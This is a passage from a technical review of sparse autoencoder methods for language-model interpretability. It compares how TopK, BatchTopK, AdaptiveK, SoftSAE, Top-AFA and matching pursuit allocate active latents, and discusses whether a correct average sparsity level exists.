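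The least frequent latents fell well below the Zipf curve. Ayonrinde calls a latent "dying" if it is in the least frequent quarter and fires less than 60% as often as the curve predicts. A second auxiliary loss treats dying latents the way AuxK treats dead ones, to try to keep them from dying completely. Training starts with Mutual Choice and both auxiliary losses, and can then continue with Feature Choice, which uses neither loss.

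In tests on layer 6 of GPT-2 small, both methods recovered more of the language model's loss than TopK at the same sparsity. The runs used only about 15 million tokens (10,000 steps of 1,536), compared with a billion for Bussmann and colleagues. But two separate projects found that a pooled count beats a fixed one on GPT-2, so the result is less likely to be an artifact of one codebase.

Ayonrinde reports no dead latents with Feature Choice at sizes up to 34 million latents, but at about 6,000 latents, TopK with its auxiliary loss had none either. For the larger sizes, the baselines come from other papers, which used different language models. Ayonrinde also attributes the 90% death rate to the 16-million-latent autoencoder, although Gao and colleagues measured it on one with 2 million. A quota makes a latent fire whether or not that helps, so a count of zero dead latents shows only that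 the rule works as designed. The quotas also need very large batches. With 34 million latents and an average L0 of 50, a batch must contain 680,000 tokens to have as many active cells as latents.

### Whether size measures complexity

Pooling across a batch lowers the squared error for a given average number of active latents. Its supporters also claim that it gives more latents to more complex inputs, but this would be true only if inputs with more concepts also had more high scores.

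If we divide B's coefficients by ten, they become 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. B still contains four concepts of similar strength, and A is still mostly one concept. But the four largest values across both inputs are now 5, 1, 0.5 and 0.4, so A gets three latents and B gets one. This gives a lower total error than two latents each (0.26 instead of 0.42), and the loss measures only the total. However, the reconstruction of B now misses 58% of B's squared length, compared with 34% under TopK.

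Scaling every input to the same length, as Gao and colleagues and Ayonrinde both do, can avoid this, but it brings back the problem that a single λ has with inputs of equal length. An input made of 25 equally strong features has much smaller coefficients than an input made of just one, so a shared cut-off may give the simple input one latent and the complex input none.

These are extreme cases. Real inputs probably mix strong and weak features, so that an activation's size is a fair guide to its importance much of the time. Ayonrinde lists the assumption that size reflects importance as a limitation, because a weak activation may be critical in a particular context, including for what the language model does next. TopK makes the same assumption when it ranks the latents of one input, but it doesn't compare activations across inputs.

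Pooling also applies a single cut-off to all latents. Suppose one latent picks up interference of up to 1.5 on tokens that lack its feature, and another stands for a feature whose true coefficient is usually 1. A cut-off of 1.2 lets through some of the first latent's interference and usually sets the second latent to zero. No single value suits both, because removing the interference takes a cut-off of at least 1.5, which is too high for the second latent. The encoder could raise the second latent's offset, but that would also inflate its value whenever it fires.

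Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of this when they compared the thresholds in trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders. As L0 increased, the BatchTopK threshold fell, as it must for more scores to pass, but the JumpReLU thresholds rose and spread further apart. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hypothesize that each JumpReLU latent can settle near its own correct cut-off, while a BatchTopK autoencoder may have an L0 that is too high for some latents and too low for others. This fits their finding that JumpReLU handles a high L0 better.

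### How far L0 drifts after training

Since k fixes the average L0 only on training batches, L0 can change with the text. In the two-input example, where k is 2 and the threshold is 2.8, the average L0 is 3 if all the inputs are like B and 1 if they are all like A. The threshold is working correctly in both cases, but anyone who uses the autoencoder on other text should measure L0 again.

On data similar to the training data, the drift is usually small. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained BatchTopK autoencoders with k = 20 and measured an average L0 of 19.0 on Pythia-160M and 19.7 on Gemma-2-2B. The drift can be larger in wide dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also used k = 20, on layer 11 of the image model CLIP. L0 stayed between 19.4 and 20.0 for dictionaries of 1,024 to 16,384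 latents, but was 22.9, almost 15% too high, with 65,536 latents. That experiment estimated a separate threshold for each latent, so it doesn't measure the error of a single global threshold. It does show that replacing the batch rule with thresholds can change L0 noticeably, so a comparison at "k = 20" should also report the measured L0.

With a pooled count, the decoder trains on many different numbers of active latents, including high ones, because the count varies across the inputs in each batch. Balagansky and colleagues think this is why their BatchTopK autoencoders kept improving as k rose above its training value. A TopK decoder trains on only one count unless the trainer uses a method such as Multi-TopK.

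### Reasons to keep the count fixed

The clearest advantage of TopK is that k means the same thing on any data. A user who moves from English prose to source code still gets k latents per token, as long as at least k scores are positive, without having to estimate a threshold or measure L0 again.

A fixed count also makes memory use predictable. Gao and colleagues store only the positions and values of the k active latents for each token and skip the multiplications by zero. In principle this cuts the compute for a training step up to sixfold, because only the encoder's forward pass still has to process every latent. BatchTopK allows similar savings in training, where the total for a batch is fixed. But it doesn't limit the count for a single token, so software that reserves space for each token has to allow for the largest count that might occur. BatchTopK also has to rank the scores of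 a whole batch together, whereas TopK can process each token separately.

TopK also makes it simpler to compare errors on a single input, because two autoencoders with the same k use the same number of latents on it. With BatchTopK, the average error can be lower even though the error on some inputs is higher, as it was for A. A researcher can also see directly from a TopK autoencoder's errors which inputs need more than k latents. BatchTopK gives those inputs more latents, so their errors stand out less.

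These advantages matter most to someone who needs exact, repeatable counts of active latents or who compares many training methods. The GPT-2 and Gemma experiments favour BatchTopK if the main goal is the lowest error at a given average count.

### Adding a penalty back to TopK

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) keeps the fixed count and addresses two other weaknesses of TopK. The reconstruction error does not directly penalize scores outside the top k, so a latent can score fairly high on many inputs where its concept is absent. TopK can also overfit to k, as Gao and colleagues described. The paper adds a penalty on the scores before the selection, in one of two forms, which is intended to reduce both problems.

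The off-support penalty is the sum of the positive scores that don't make the top k. With k = 2, it is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 for input A and 3 + 2 = 5 for input B, if all four latents are in use elsewhere in the batch. The penalty pushes each latent to score high where it is among the strongest and near zero elsewhere. Since the penalty doesn't apply to the selected latents, it doesn't shrink the values that the reconstruction uses.

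The ratio penalty is the sum of all the scores, selected or not, divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. The square of this ratio is a rough count of the latents that matter, which comes to 1.7 for A and 3.8 for B. Shrinking every score by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged, so the autoencoder has to concentrate the input on fewer latents to lower the penalty.

Both penalties apply only to latents that reach the top k on at least one input in the batch. Without this restriction, the penalties would push down latents that get no opposing push from the reconstruction. In one CLIP configuration, removing the restriction raised the number of dead latents from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192.

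Jacquier and colleagues trained on activations from three image models, with two image collections and k set to 32, 64 and 128. Their main measure of interpretability is a monosemanticity score, which is high when the images that activate a latent resemble one another. At k = 32 on the ImageNet collection, the average scores were:

| Image model | Plain TopK | Off-support penalty | Ratio penalty |
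|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.586 |
| Supervised vision transformer | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 |

Reconstruction stayed about the same or improved slightly. The gain depends on the image model, and for SigLIP2 it is close to zero with the ratio penalty. The score also somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because Jacquier and colleagues chose each penalty weight to maximise that score on validation data. A second measure, the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common class, also rose. For the supervised model at k = 32, the off-support penalty raised it from 0.24 to 0.38.

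The penalties also reduced overfitting to k. When a user kept more latents than in training, plain TopK's error rose again, while the error of both penalised versions barely changed. When a user kept fewer latents than in training, only the ratio penalty helped, because it had moved most of the information into the few strongest latents.

This approach adds a penalty weight, which Jacquier and colleagues tuned separately for every combination of image model, dataset, k and penalty. This brings back some of the tuning that TopK was meant to avoid. However, a poor choice does less harm than under L1, because the weight no longer decides how many latents are active, the gains held over a broad range of values, and a weight close to zero gives ordinary TopK. All the evidence comes from image models, and Jacquier and colleagues leave combining the penalty with BatchTopK to future work.

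Neither penalty changes how many latents each input gets. With k = 2, input B still loses two of its four concepts, and the off-support penalty pushes the scores of those two concepts towards zero even though B contains them.

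## Predicting how many latents each input needs

TopK, BatchTopK and the penalty methods choose latents by their scores. Another option is to first predict from the whole activation how many latents it should get. Ayonrinde relates allocating latents to adaptive computation, in which a neural network learns to use less computation on easy examples and more on difficult ones. The predictor needs a measure of difficulty, and the published methods use ratings of the text, the reconstruction error, or the length of the activation.

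### From a rating of the text to a value of k

Yao and colleagues released AdaptiveK in August 2025 and published it in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026. In the method's first step, another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, rates passages of 1,024 tokens on six aspects. A weighted average of these ratings gives each passage a complexity score from 0 to 10. Density of ideas counts for 25%, vocabulary and syntax for 20% each, specialist knowledge for 15%, and logical structure and reliance on outside context for 10% each. Yao and colleagues collected scores for 250,000 training passages and 10,000 test passages.

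A linear probe then predicts the score, so new inputs don't have to be rated. The predicted score is q = w·x + b, where x is the activation of the passage's last token, and w and b come from ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). Across eight language models, the rank correlation between the predictions and GPT-4.1-mini's scores ranged from 0.76 for Pythia-70M to 0.85 for Qwen-3-8B, with typical errors of 1.1 to 1.4 points. On Pythia-70M, a small neural network (ordinary correlation 0.74) and a set of decision trees (0.71) did about as well as the linear probe (0.72). These results are good evidence that the last token's activation contains a roughly linear signal for the ratings.

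A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, turns the predicted score into a count:

k = 20 + (320 − 20) / (1 + exp(−s·(q/10 − 0.5)))

With the default steepness s = 6, a score of 0 gives k = 34, 5 gives 170 and 10 gives 306. The autoencoder then keeps the k highest latent scores, as TopK does. Yao and colleagues also list a steepness of 0.6, which gives the same curve if it multiplies q − 5 instead of q/10 − 0.5. They describe a "base k" of 80 as the value at the midpoint, but the formula gives 170 there, and their printed examples match the formula.

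Training has three phases. The first fits the probe. In the second, which takes 90% of the remaining run, the probe stays frozen while the autoencoder learns from the squared error, a small L1 penalty and an auxiliary loss for dead latents. In the third, the probe trains alongside the autoencoder, using its error on the ratings and a penalty for moving away from its original weights. The run has only 122 steps, so this third phase lasts about 12.

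As the equations are written, the reconstruction error never influences k. Only the k highest scores are kept, so the output changes only when k passes a whole number, and the error gives the probe's weights no gradient. The probe learns to predict the ratings, but training does not test whether highly rated passages benefit from more latents.

The average k in each band of scores was as follows:

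| GPT-4.1-mini score | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 140.3 | 112.3 | 98.5 |
| 2–4 | 164.9 | 151.4 | 142.9 |
| 4–6 | 183.6 | 178.0 | 177.2 |
| 6–8 | 222.8 | 227.5 | 231.5 |
| 8–10 | 269.1 | 274.8 | 278.5 |

Yao and colleagues take this pattern as confirmation that complex texts get more latents. But the formula makes k rise with the predicted score, so the pattern confirms only that the probe works. The simplest passages also get too many latents. Under the formula, a passage with a score of 1 should get 45, but the lowest band averages 99 to 140 because the imperfect probe pulls its predictions towards the middle of the scale.

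### How AdaptiveK compares with other autoencoders

Yao and colleagues compared AdaptiveK with seven other designs, all with 16,384 latents. In their plots for eight language models, AdaptiveK had a lower squared error and a higher explained variance than any other design at the same average L0. Some of the other designs needed more than ten times as many active latents to match it.

Every autoencoder in the comparison trained on the same 250,000 activations, which is too few to show how well any of these designs can perform. AdaptiveK explained 0.743 of the variance on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an average of 214 active latents. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) trained TopK autoencoders of the same width on the same layer for about 146,000 steps and reached 0.828 with only 20 active latents. The two experiments used different text, and Yao and colleagues used only the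 last token of each passage, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But the gap is large enough to suggest that AdaptiveK leads because it learns fastest in the first hundred steps, and that the other methods might catch up or overtake it with more training.

In *SAEBench* tests by Yao and colleagues, AdaptiveK had a mean absorption fraction of 0.014 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.131 on Pythia-160M. The Gemma figure is lower than those of published autoencoders trained on 2,000 times as much data. There are two likely reasons for this besides efficiency, which Yao and colleagues say it shows. First, absorption tends to fall as L0 rises. For the TopK autoencoders in the *SoftSAE* experiments, it fell from 0.255 at k = 20 to 0.048 at k = 320. Second, after 122 steps an autoencoder may have learned few specific latents that could take over the direction of a general one.

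For most of the other tests, the baselines had the same small training set. One test changes latents to alter a single fact about an entity, such as which country Paris is in, and checks that other facts, such as the language spoken there, stay the same. AdaptiveK scored 0.62 overall on Gemma-2-2B and was about twice as good at changing the intended fact as other designs with a similar L0. It was also the best at removing a false association, such as one between gender and profession, from a classifier on Pythia-160M. A classifier with access to only one latent kept about 82% of the accuracy it had with all of them, although Matryoshka autoencoders, which train several nested dictionaries at once, concentrated information slightly better. These results favour AdaptiveK for very short runs, but don't show how it would do after normal training.

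### Whether AdaptiveK ends the search for a sparsity setting

According to Yao and colleagues, AdaptiveK removes the need for extensive tuning because one run replaces a sweep. The trainer still chooses the bounds on k, though, and their results on Gemma-2-2B show how much the upper bound matters:

| Upper bound on k | Steepness s | Range of k on test texts | Average k | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
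| 320 | 2 | 143–225 | 188 | 0.738 |
| 320 | 6 | 96–291 | 214 | 0.743 |
| 320 | 12 | 58–315 | 232 | 0.742 |
| 480 | 6 | 132–435 | 313 | 0.768 |
| 640 | 6 | 170–579 | 415 | 0.789 |

Doubling the upper bound nearly doubled the average k and raised explained variance from 0.743 to 0.789. The bound therefore controls sparsity much as k does in TopK. Someone who doesn't know whether 214 or 415 latents would give a better dictionary still has to train both and compare them.

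The first three rows test the main idea more directly, because the steepness s controls how much k differs between texts. Widening the range of k from 143–225 to 58–315 raised explained variance by only 0.004 and used 23% more latents on average. At s = 0, every text would get 170 latents, and the method would become TopK with a small L1 penalty. Yao and colleagues list no such run, but the result at s = 2 suggests that it would reconstruct almost as well. They describe the small differences as robustness to the choice of s, but these differences also mean that most of AdaptiveK's advantage over the baselines must come from something other than varying k.

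They also tried different curves. An exponential curve used an average of 144 latents and explained 0.78 of the variance, while the sigmoid used 214 and explained 0.80. The sigmoid's score is higher here than in the table, probably because this comparison used another layer. Their layer-by-layer results are 0.74 at layer 12 and 0.80 at layer 8.

Yao and colleagues give the remaining L1 term a weight of 0.005 and divide it by the length of the input activation. If all activations become ten times as long, this term stays the same while the squared error grows a hundredfold, so a weight chosen on one model may be too small for another. The term doesn't seem to cause much shrinkage. When a reconstruction has the length that minimizes squared error, the ratio of its length to the original's equals the cosine similarity between the two. On Gemma-2-2B, the average ratio was 0.921 and the average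 cosine similarity was 0.909, so the reconstructions were not too short overall.

The claimed time saving is also doubtful. AdaptiveK took 11,084 minutes on Gemma-2-2B, while one run of each baseline took 13,773 to 13,955 minutes. Yao and colleagues multiply the baselines' time by six to cover six sparsity levels, and conclude that AdaptiveK is more than six times as fast. But six TopK runs produce six dictionaries, whereas AdaptiveK produces only one. For one dictionary at one chosen count, AdaptiveK saves about 20% of the time. Even that saving is hard to explain, because AdaptiveK does everything TopK does and also trains and runs a probe.

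A total of 11,084 minutes is about 91 minutes for each of the 122 training steps. Updating an autoencoder of this size takes a fraction of a second, so nearly all the time must be spent elsewhere, presumably running the language model over 1,024 tokens to collect each activation. The 250,000 activations of Gemma-2-2B would occupy about 2.3 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so a researcher could store them once and reuse them for every run. A sweep over six values of k would then take only slightly longer than a single run.

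Unlike the baselines, AdaptiveK needs GPT-4.1-mini to read about 256 million tokens to rate the training passages. Yao and colleagues treat the ratings as preprocessing, so the reported times probably exclude them. The ratings can be reused for other language models, and a trainer could rate only a sample of a larger training set. Still, Yao and colleagues say the cost of the ratings is why their training set was so small.

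Most users of sparse autoencoders want to examine every token, whereas AdaptiveK learns from ratings of whole passages. Yao and colleagues tested six token positions on Gemma-2-9B, and k was 267 at position 10, 282 at position 100, 285 or 286 at positions 200 to 800, and 290 at position 1,000. They cite the stable reconstruction at these positions as evidence that the method works for individual tokens. But k hardly changed along the passage, so a comma and a technical term in the same article might get nearly the same number of latents, whereas BatchTopK can give them very different numbers.

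### Learning k from the reconstruction error

SoftSAE, which Stępień and colleagues introduced in May 2026, needs no ratings. A small neural network with one hidden layer reads the activation and outputs

k̂ = k_max · sigmoid(network(x))

The trainer chooses an average budget of k latents per input, and k_max is twice k. With k = 40, no input can get more than 80 latents. The hidden layer starts with a copy of the encoder's weights and is as wide as the dictionary, so it adds about half as many weights as the autoencoder already has.

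Training this network requires a version of TopK whose output changes smoothly with k̂. SoftSAE multiplies each latent by a weight between 0 and 1 instead of keeping or dropping it, and the weights add up to k̂. If k̂ is 2.5 and the scores are 3.0, 1.5, 1.4 and 0.2, the weights might be 1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0. A small increase in k̂ raises some of the weights and changes the reconstruction a little, so the squared error has a slope with respect to k̂, which it lacks in AdaptiveK.

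The soft weights also let the autoencoder pass information through many latents whose weights are tiny but not zero. Stępień and colleagues prevent this near the end of training by freezing the network that predicts k̂, rounding its output to a whole number and keeping exactly that many latents. On Gemma-2-2B, they do this for the last 10,000 steps. The finished autoencoder selects latents the same way.

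More latents nearly always reduce the error, so the loss also has to make them costly. SoftSAE adds the penalty

(λ/β) · ln(1 + exp(β·(average k̂ − k)))

With the published settings, λ = 1 and β = 5, the penalty is about 0.001 when the average is one latent below the budget, 0.14 at the budget, and 1.0 one latent above it. The penalty applies to the average over a batch, so inputs can use different numbers of latents without being penalized for it. The *Gemma Scope 2* penalty, however, discourages such differences.

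This penalty can still leave the average k̂ above or below the budget. Its slope with respect to that average is never more than λ. If one more latent per input would reduce the squared error by 0.01, the average settles about 0.9 latents below the budget. If it would reduce the error by more than 1, the penalty is too weak, and the average rises until the reduction becomes smaller or k̂ reaches its maximum. The right λ therefore depends on the scale of the activations, as with the older penalties.

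On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Stępień and colleagues compared SoftSAE with three other designs at five budgets. In the last four columns, the first number is the explained variance, where higher is better, and the second is the absorption fraction, where lower is better:

| k | SoftSAE's measured L0 | SoftSAE | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.0 | 0.821 / 0.299 | 0.828 / 0.255 | 0.831 / 0.317 | 0.818 / 0.105 |
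| 40 | 36.7 | 0.846 / 0.226 | 0.857 / 0.275 | 0.857 / 0.267 | 0.845 / 0.056 |
| 80 | 74.4 | 0.874 / 0.093 | 0.882 / 0.159 | 0.882 / 0.116 | 0.869 / 0.015 |
| 160 | 152.7 | 0.891 / 0.038 | 0.904 / 0.060 | 0.904 / 0.064 | 0.892 / 0.004 |
| 320 | 302.4 | 0.920 / 0.029 | 0.927 / 0.048 | 0.928 / 0.072 | 0.914 / 0.110 |

SoftSAE explained less variance than TopK at every budget. Part of the gap arises because SoftSAE used 5 to 10% fewer latents than its budget. Interpolating between TopK's results gives an explained variance of about 0.853 at an L0 of 36.7, which is still about 0.007 higher than SoftSAE's. Predicting k for each input therefore didn't improve reconstruction here, even though the predictor was trained to improve it.

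SoftSAE had less absorption than TopK at every budget except k = 20. Matryoshka autoencoders had far less than either up to k = 160, but SoftSAE had the least at k = 320. On the test for removing false associations, SoftSAE scored 0.139 at k = 40, compared with 0.108 for TopK and 0.195 for Matryoshka. At k = 80, SoftSAE scored 0.100, TopK 0.101 and Matryoshka 0.203. The paper gives one value per setting, and *SAEBench* scores vary considerably between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

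The results on the image model CLIP are similar. SoftSAE reconstructed about as well as TopK, and its L0 was 2 to 7% above the budget. BatchTopK explained slightly more variance than SoftSAE at all six budgets after adjusting for the differences in L0, so the published numbers don't support Stępień and colleagues' claim that SoftSAE slightly outperformed it.

Training SoftSAE on Gemma-2-2B took about 6 hours, compared with 2.5 for the other designs, and on CLIP it took 2 hours instead of 1.5. Soft selection accounts for most of the extra time, and Stępień and colleagues warn that it becomes a bottleneck with dictionaries of around 65,000 latents. They also chose the hyperparameters through an extensive Bayesian sweep, an automated search that uses earlier runs to pick the next settings. SoftSAE makes the search larger because it adds several hyperparameters, including λ, β, the sharpness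 of the soft weights and the time of the switch to exact selection, and the trainer still has to choose the budget k.

### Adding latents until they account for the input

An autoencoder can also rank its latents and add them one by one until a stopping rule applies. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, base such a rule on the length of the activation. If the dictionary's directions have length one and are at right angles, then

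‖x‖² = z₁² + z₂² + … + zₘ²

The list of latent values then has the same Euclidean length as the activation. Top-AFA (for "approximate feature activation") keeps the fewest latents whose combined length comes close to the activation's. Suppose an activation has length 5.2 and the largest latent values are 4, 3, 1.5 and 1. The combined length is 4 after one latent, 5 after two and 5.22 after three, so the autoencoder keeps three.

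Two activations can have the same length even if one contains a single strong feature and the other contains 25 weak ones. A shared threshold fails in this case, but Top-AFA would keep one latent for the first and 25 for the second, provided the encoder computes the right scores.

Real directions overlap, and Lee and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error. If ε is the largest overlap between two directions and h is the number of latents, the sum of the squared latent values lies between

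‖x‖² / (1 + ε(h − 1)) and ‖x‖² / (1 − ε(h − 1))

For realistic dictionaries this range is too wide to be useful. The experiments on GPT-2 used 12,288 directions in 768 dimensions, so some pair must have an overlap of at least 0.035. That makes ε(h − 1) at least 429, so there is no upper limit, and the lower limit is less than 1/400 of ‖x‖². The bound covers the worst case, in which every latent is active and all the overlaps add up. In practice, overlaps with opposite signs partly cancel, so the two lengths may be much closer than the theorem guarantees, but this has to be tested.

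Lee and colleagues also add a term to the loss that penalises the squared difference between the two lengths. Top-AFA had a lower reconstruction error than the TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders they trained on layers 6 and 8 of GPT-2, but not on layer 7. They claim that top-AFA removes the need to tune k. But the improvement appeared only with the extra loss term, and when that term's weight was not 1/32, the method did worse than ordinary TopK. They say they don't know why. Someone using another model may therefore have to tune this weight instead of k.

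Matching pursuit, a method from classical sparse coding, stops according to what the reconstruction still misses. Costa and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, use it as the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. It starts with the whole activation as the remainder and repeats three steps:

1. It finds the dictionary direction that best matches the remainder.
2. It adds that latent with the value that removes as much of the remainder as possible.
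3. It subtracts the latent's contribution and continues with what is left.

This helps when directions overlap. Suppose two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and the input is 3 times the first. An encoder that scores each direction separately gives them 3.0 and 2.4, so TopK with k = 2 keeps both. Matching pursuit picks the first, which leaves no remainder, so it does not pick the second.

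A stopping rule could end the process when the remainder's squared length falls below, say, 10% of the input's. In the earlier example of two inputs with perpendicular directions, input A has coefficients 5, 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and input B has 4, 3, 3 and 2. This rule would give A one latent and B four. B would still get four if all its coefficients were ten times smaller, whereas pooling across the two inputs would leave it with one. The trainer would have to choose the threshold, which would control the average L0.

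Costa and colleagues train with a fixed number of steps and suggest aiming for a chosen reconstruction level after training. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a companion paper, explains that the number of steps can change without retraining because each step removes part of the remainder or leaves it unchanged, so extra steps never increase the error. In tests on the image model DINOv2, reconstruction kept improving with more steps, while TopK autoencoders could get worse when k was raised above its training value. On four image models, matching pursuit also explained more variance than the other designs at a similar L0.

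Better reconstruction may be misleading here. On artificial data with known features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that matching pursuit reduced the error by exploiting overlaps between features, without learning their true directions. Bricken and colleagues had a similar worry about stronger searches when they chose a simple encoder. Costa and colleagues built their matching pursuit design to study hierarchical features, and say they didn't intend it as a superior general design. In a small artificial example with 20 such features, it recovered the structure better than the alternatives.

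There is little evidence for stopping early during training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso left it out of their version because it complicates training and hadn't been shown to improve results. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also trains matching-pursuit autoencoders at seven fixed L0 levels from 15 to 45. Matching pursuit is also slower to run, because each added latent requires another comparison of the remainder with the dictionary. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) describes BeFOND, an encoder with repeated steps, and in experiments on artificial data trains it at depths of 1 to 10 and tests it at a depth of 200.

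### What "complexity" should mean

Supporters of these methods want an input with more concepts to get more latents, but none of the three measures counts concepts. GPT-4.1-mini rates a text on its rare words, long sentences, nested clauses and specialist knowledge, which mainly make it hard to read. In Yao and colleagues' examples, a data file of French job titles is rated 1.2 and gets 95 latents, while a page of mathematical definitions is rated 9.6 and gets 294. The job titles mention hotels, dairies, ski lifts and customs officers, and it isn't obvious that they involve only a third as many concepts as the definitions. The autoencoder also reconstructs only the last token's activation, which may not represent everything in the passage.

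To test whether the ratings are useful for setting k, a researcher could train an ordinary TopK autoencoder and check whether its reconstruction error rises with the rating. If it reconstructed hard texts at least as well as easy ones at the same k, there would be little reason to give hard texts more latents. Yao and colleagues report errors averaged over all their test texts, which don't show whether error rises with the rating.

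The reconstruction error has the advantage of being measured on the activation itself. Stępień and colleagues criticise BatchTopK for treating several high scores as a sign of several concepts, when they may reflect redundancy or noise. But they train their own predictor on the same kind of squared error, which creates much the same incentive. Giving latents to an input whose activation has a small norm reduces this error only slightly, however many concepts the input contains.

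Stępień and colleagues support their approach with images that get unusually high or low k̂. Single birds on plain backgrounds get few latents, while crowded scenes and images containing text get many. Covering parts of a complex image with black rectangles lowers k̂, but blurring those parts or filling them in with background lowers it more. The predictor therefore seems to respond partly to sharp edges, including ones that add no concept. These examples often match intuition, but Stępień and colleagues don't compare k̂ with a count of the objects in each image.

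*SoftSAE* bases its theoretical argument on local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways the data can vary around a given point. This number can differ from the number of concepts in the input. A concept that always has the same strength when present needs a latent but adds no direction of variation. The days of the week can form a circle in activation space, which has one dimension but takes more than one straight direction to describe. The *SoftSAE* experiments don't measure intrinsic dimension, so they can't show whether k̂ follows it.

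Lee and colleagues note that if every latent were either 0 or 1, the squared length of an activation, ‖x‖², would approximately equal the number of active features. In real models, features differ in strength, and one strong feature can make an activation longer than many weak ones do, so length alone doesn't give the count. Top-AFA partly avoids this problem by comparing the length with the latents' actual scores, but it then depends on the encoder to separate real features from interference.

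Artificial data allows a more direct test. Each input in *SynthSAEBench* contains a known set of features, 34 on average, so a researcher can compare the predicted k with the true number for each input. Neither AdaptiveK's nor SoftSAE's published experiments include this comparison. A result showing that k followed the number of features even when their strengths varied would support using a separate predictor. If k mainly followed the size of the activation, BatchTopK would already provide most of the benefit without the extra network.

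## Finding the right average number of active latents

However a method divides latents between inputs, someone has to choose the average number active per input (L0). Most papers treat this as a free choice. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a post from the project behind *Sparse but Wrong*, describes the usual assumptions: of two autoencoders with the same L0, the one with lower reconstruction error is better, and any reasonably small L0 is as valid as any other. Under these assumptions, lowering L0 from 100 to 50 makes each description shorter and less accurate but leaves the directions in the dictionary largely unchanged.

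In *Sparse but Wrong* (ICML 2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso dispute both assumptions. They claim that there is a correct L0, equal to the average number of features present in an activation, and that an autoencoder trained at a different L0 learns wrong directions. Their main evidence comes from artificial data, where they know the true features.

### Training with too few active latents

The smallest dataset has five orthogonal features, and an average of two are present in each input. One feature, f₀, is correlated with each of the other four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders on this data with an L0 of 1.8 instead of 2. The latents for the other four features each contained a positive component of f₀ when the correlation was 0.4, a negative component when it was −0.4, and none when it was zero. This mixing grew worse as L0 fell from 2.0 to 1.7. Below 1.7, the latents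 barely resembled the features.

A larger dataset has 50 perpendicular features with random correlations, and about 11 are present in each input. An autoencoder with 50 latents and an L0 of 11 learned all 50 features exactly. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for common features were affected most. At an L0 of 18, many latents were correct, but others were mixtures.

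Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then took the correct dictionary from the run at 11 and allowed it only five latents per input. Its squared error was 4.88, while the dictionary trained at five reached 2.73. The error of 4.88 is about what we should expect, because the correct dictionary has to leave out about six features per input, mostly the weaker ones. Feature strengths are close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so each omitted feature adds about 0.8 to the error, or 4.8 in total. The dictionary trained at five has a lower error because a single mixed latent can reconstruct parts of several features that tend to occur together. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained dictionaries explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one.

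This is a serious problem for comparing methods by their sparsity–reconstruction curves. Below the true L0, the correct dictionary has the worse curve, so a training method that finds the real features could score worse than one that is better at mixing them. Matching the methods' L0 does not prevent this if the shared value is too low, but researchers still have to do it. In *From States to Dynamics* (2026), eight designs trained at their default settings ended up with L0 values from 32.5 to 1,808, which makes a direct comparison meaningless.

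### Why the loss rewards mixing

Suppose there are two perpendicular features, both of strength 1, and the autoencoder can use one latent per input. Only the first feature is present in 40% of inputs, both are present in another 40%, and the remaining 20% are empty. If the first latent points exactly in the first feature's direction, it reconstructs the single-feature inputs perfectly but misses the second feature on inputs with both, so the average error is 0.4.

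If the first latent instead points between the two features, in a ratio of 60 to 40, the error becomes 0.31 on the single-feature inputs and 0.08 on the inputs with both, so the average falls to 0.15. This example from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso keeps the second latent fixed on the second feature. Pointing the first latent at the first feature and the second halfway between the two would reduce the error to zero. That dictionary also has a latent that mixes the features, so their conclusion still holds.

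They also prove a more general theorem for TopK autoencoders with any number of features. Suppose that on some inputs containing feature j, latent i is active but the latent for j doesn't make the top k. Then tilting latent i slightly towards j lowers the average error, so the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum, and training that started from it would move away.

The proof works because the benefit of a small tilt is much larger than its cost. If both features have strength 1 and the tilt is ε, the error on inputs where the autoencoder misses j changes from 1 to

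(1 − ε)² / (1 + ε²)

On inputs where latent i is active and j is absent, the error rises from 0 to ε²/(1 + ε²). A tilt of 0.1 therefore lowers the error by about 0.2 on the first kind of input and raises it by about 0.01 on the second. With a tilt of 0.01, the error falls by about 0.02 on the first kind and rises by about 0.0001 on the second. However rarely the autoencoder misses j, a small enough tilt lowers the average error.

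The theorem assumes that the features are perpendicular, that the encoder and decoder share their weights, and that the autoencoder has no offsets. The last assumption matters a great deal. As stated, the theorem predicts a tilt towards the missed feature even when the features are uncorrelated, and never a tilt away from it. But the five-feature experiment found no mixing when the features were uncorrelated and negative mixing when they were negatively correlated.

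An earlier experiment suggests why. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an autoencoder with a single latent on two features. When the features were independent, the latent learned the first one correctly. The decoder's offset absorbed the second at 0.2 of its strength, matching the share of inputs that contained it. Once the offset covers a feature's average level, tilting the latent helps only if the feature is more or less common when the latent is active, meaning the two are correlated. The sign of the correlation gives the direction of the tilt. The theorem therefore describes a simplified autoencoder, and real ones probably mix only correlated features. This may make little difference in a language model, where few features are likely to be independent.

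### Too few latents in the dictionary

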